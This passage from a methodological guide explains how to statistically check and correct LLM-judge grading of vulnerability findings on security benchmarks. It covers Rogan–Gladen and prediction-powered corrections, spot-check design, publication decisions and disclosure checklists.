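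| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong ranking look more certain. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, and even its interval excluded the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the systems, but a shared correction can mislead even when J shows no clear difference. In mathematics, the judge's J did not clearly differ between the two models, which were almost tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

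Grading exam answers without a key is harder than matching findings, so distortions should be smaller in a security benchmark, but they do occur. SEC-bench Pro's judge missed about 7% of GPT-5.5's real successes on Linux and none of Claude's. A high overall agreement rate does little to rule out such distortions. Dorner and colleagues show that even if a judge agrees with people on 96% of the decisions for each system, its errors can move either score by up to 4 points in either direction. Without further evidence, only a gap of more than 8 points between two systems would reliably show which is better.

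Many published gaps between systems are much smaller. In the EVMbench rerun by Peng and colleagues, a system with 30 credits out of 120 ranks 16th and one with 32 ranks 13th, so two extra credits would move the lower system up three places. A typical system would receive about two false credits at the false-match rate from the retest on altered reports, but by chance some would receive none and others four or more. Peng and colleagues also ran most configurations only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

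A judge may rank systems correctly but misjudge the size of the gap between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw and AI-refined versions of source code reconstructed from compiled programs. A model judge and a human rater both preferred the refined version in nearly all of 20 pairs, but the judge's average score gap was 2.8 times the human's. They disagreed mainly on scores for the raw versions. The study had only one human rater, so it can't show which of them was wrong.

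### Checking the decisions on which systems differ

Checking the grader separately for each system requires many true matches. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% sensitivity on one system and 80% on another requires about 76 true matches per system. A system with 40% recall on a 120-entry key has only 48. On a benchmark of this size, a team that cares about the ranking may have to read every grading decision for the leading systems.

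A human spot check can start with the entries on which two systems received different verdicts, because these account for the whole gap between their scores from the judge. In an invented example, system X has 35 credits and system Y has 30.

| Judge's verdicts | Entries | Reviewers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Both credited | 22 | Not yet checked |
| Only X credited | 13 | Y also reported 3 of them |
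| Only Y credited | 8 | X also reported 1 of them |
| Neither credited | 77 | Not yet checked |

The team's review of 21 entries cuts X's lead from 5 credits (13 to 8) to 3 (10 to 7 on the entries where the systems really differ). If the systems were equally good and each of those entries were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 63% of the time, so the result gives no reason to rank X above Y.

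The two systems could also differ on the other 99 entries, for example if Y reported a vulnerability that the judge credited to neither system. Reviewers should read a random sample of these entries and, if they find errors, read the rest. They should also see the two reports in random order without the verdicts, because a reviewer who knows that an entry is in dispute also knows that the judge accepted exactly one report.

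### Deciding what to publish

Before the check, the team should write down its claim and the largest error the claim allows. "Fewer than a quarter of the findings match" allows a much larger error than "15% of the findings match, give or take 2 points".

| Result of the spot check | Decision |
|---|---|
| The correction, including its margin, is too small to affect the claim | Publish the judge's score and the results of the check |
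| The correction affects the claim, and its margin is narrow enough to be useful | Publish the corrected score next to the raw one |
| The claim concerns only accepted findings, and there are few enough to read | Review all accepted findings |
| Many errors have the same cause, or the margin is too wide to be useful | Revise the judge and test it on a fresh sample |
| The gap between systems lies within the margin, or the judge may treat the systems differently | Publish the scores but withhold the ranking |

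In the example, the correction is 3 points, plus or minus 2.7, so the true share is probably between 15.3% and 20.7%. The first claim still holds, so the team can publish the raw score. The second claim does not, because the correction could exceed 5 points, so the team should publish 18% with its interval.

Reviewing every accepted finding would lower the example's score from 15.0% to 14.4%, making it less accurate, because the missed matches would still be uncounted. Such a review suits a claim like "the system found at least 144 known vulnerabilities", which only false matches could make untrue.

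A team that revises its judge should first look for gaps in the matching rule, then rewrite the instructions plainly. Dev and colleagues tested five ways of building automated graders and found that a single clear rubric reduced grading errors the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points against their baseline. Automatic prompt optimisation often did worse, sometimes because it fitted the prompt too closely to the synthetic cases used for tuning. None of their tasks involved vulnerability reports. If the revised judge also fails on its fresh sample, people may have to grade the benchmark.

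### When to check again

A spot check applies only to the judge, prompt and answer key used and the kinds of report sampled. If any of these changes, the grading needs a new check, though that does not always require new human work.

When the judge model or its prompt changes, the team can recalculate the error rates by running the new judge on findings that people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to develop the new version. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun a fixed set of labelled findings before each round of grading and investigate any verdict that changes.

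A new system needs new human labels, because the judge may misgrade its reports in new ways. The same applies when a system starts writing much shorter or longer reports, or when the benchmark adds a different kind of software. Once a judge has performed equally well on several systems, a smaller sample may be enough for the next one. If only the share of matches changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction can still use the old error rates, but prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample.

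If the answer key changes, labels for unchanged entries remain valid, but a finding previously marked "real but not in the key" may match a new entry.

### What to disclose

Fiedler's checklist for studies with model judges asks for the type of correction, the judge's error rates and the meaning of each interval. A report of a spot check on vulnerability findings should disclose somewhat more:

- the matching rule and the version of the answer key
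- the judge's model version, settings and full prompt
- what counts as one decision (a finding, an entry, or a pair of the two)
- how the team drew the sample, from how many codebases, and how many decisions came from each system
- who reviewed the findings, what they could see, and how often they disagreed before discussion
- the four counts of correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections, for each system
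- how many cases the reviewers marked "cannot tell", and how the results change if all of them go one way or the other
- the raw and corrected scores, the method of correction, and whether the systems shared one set of error rates
- what each interval covers, such as only these findings or also new codebases
- whether anyone used the checked findings to choose or tune the judge

Most of this fits in a short paragraph. For the 1,000 findings, it could read: "We drew 200 of the system's 1,000 findings at random. Two security engineers reviewed each one without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled their 12 disagreements. The judge had accepted 30 findings, 1 of them wrongly, and rejected 170, 7 of them wrongly. The raw share of matches is 15%, which prediction-powered inference corrects to 18%, with a 95% interval of 15.3% to 20.7% for this set of findings. We did not use these findings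 to tune the judge." The rule, the prompt and the anonymised verdicts can go in an appendix so readers can repeat the calculation.
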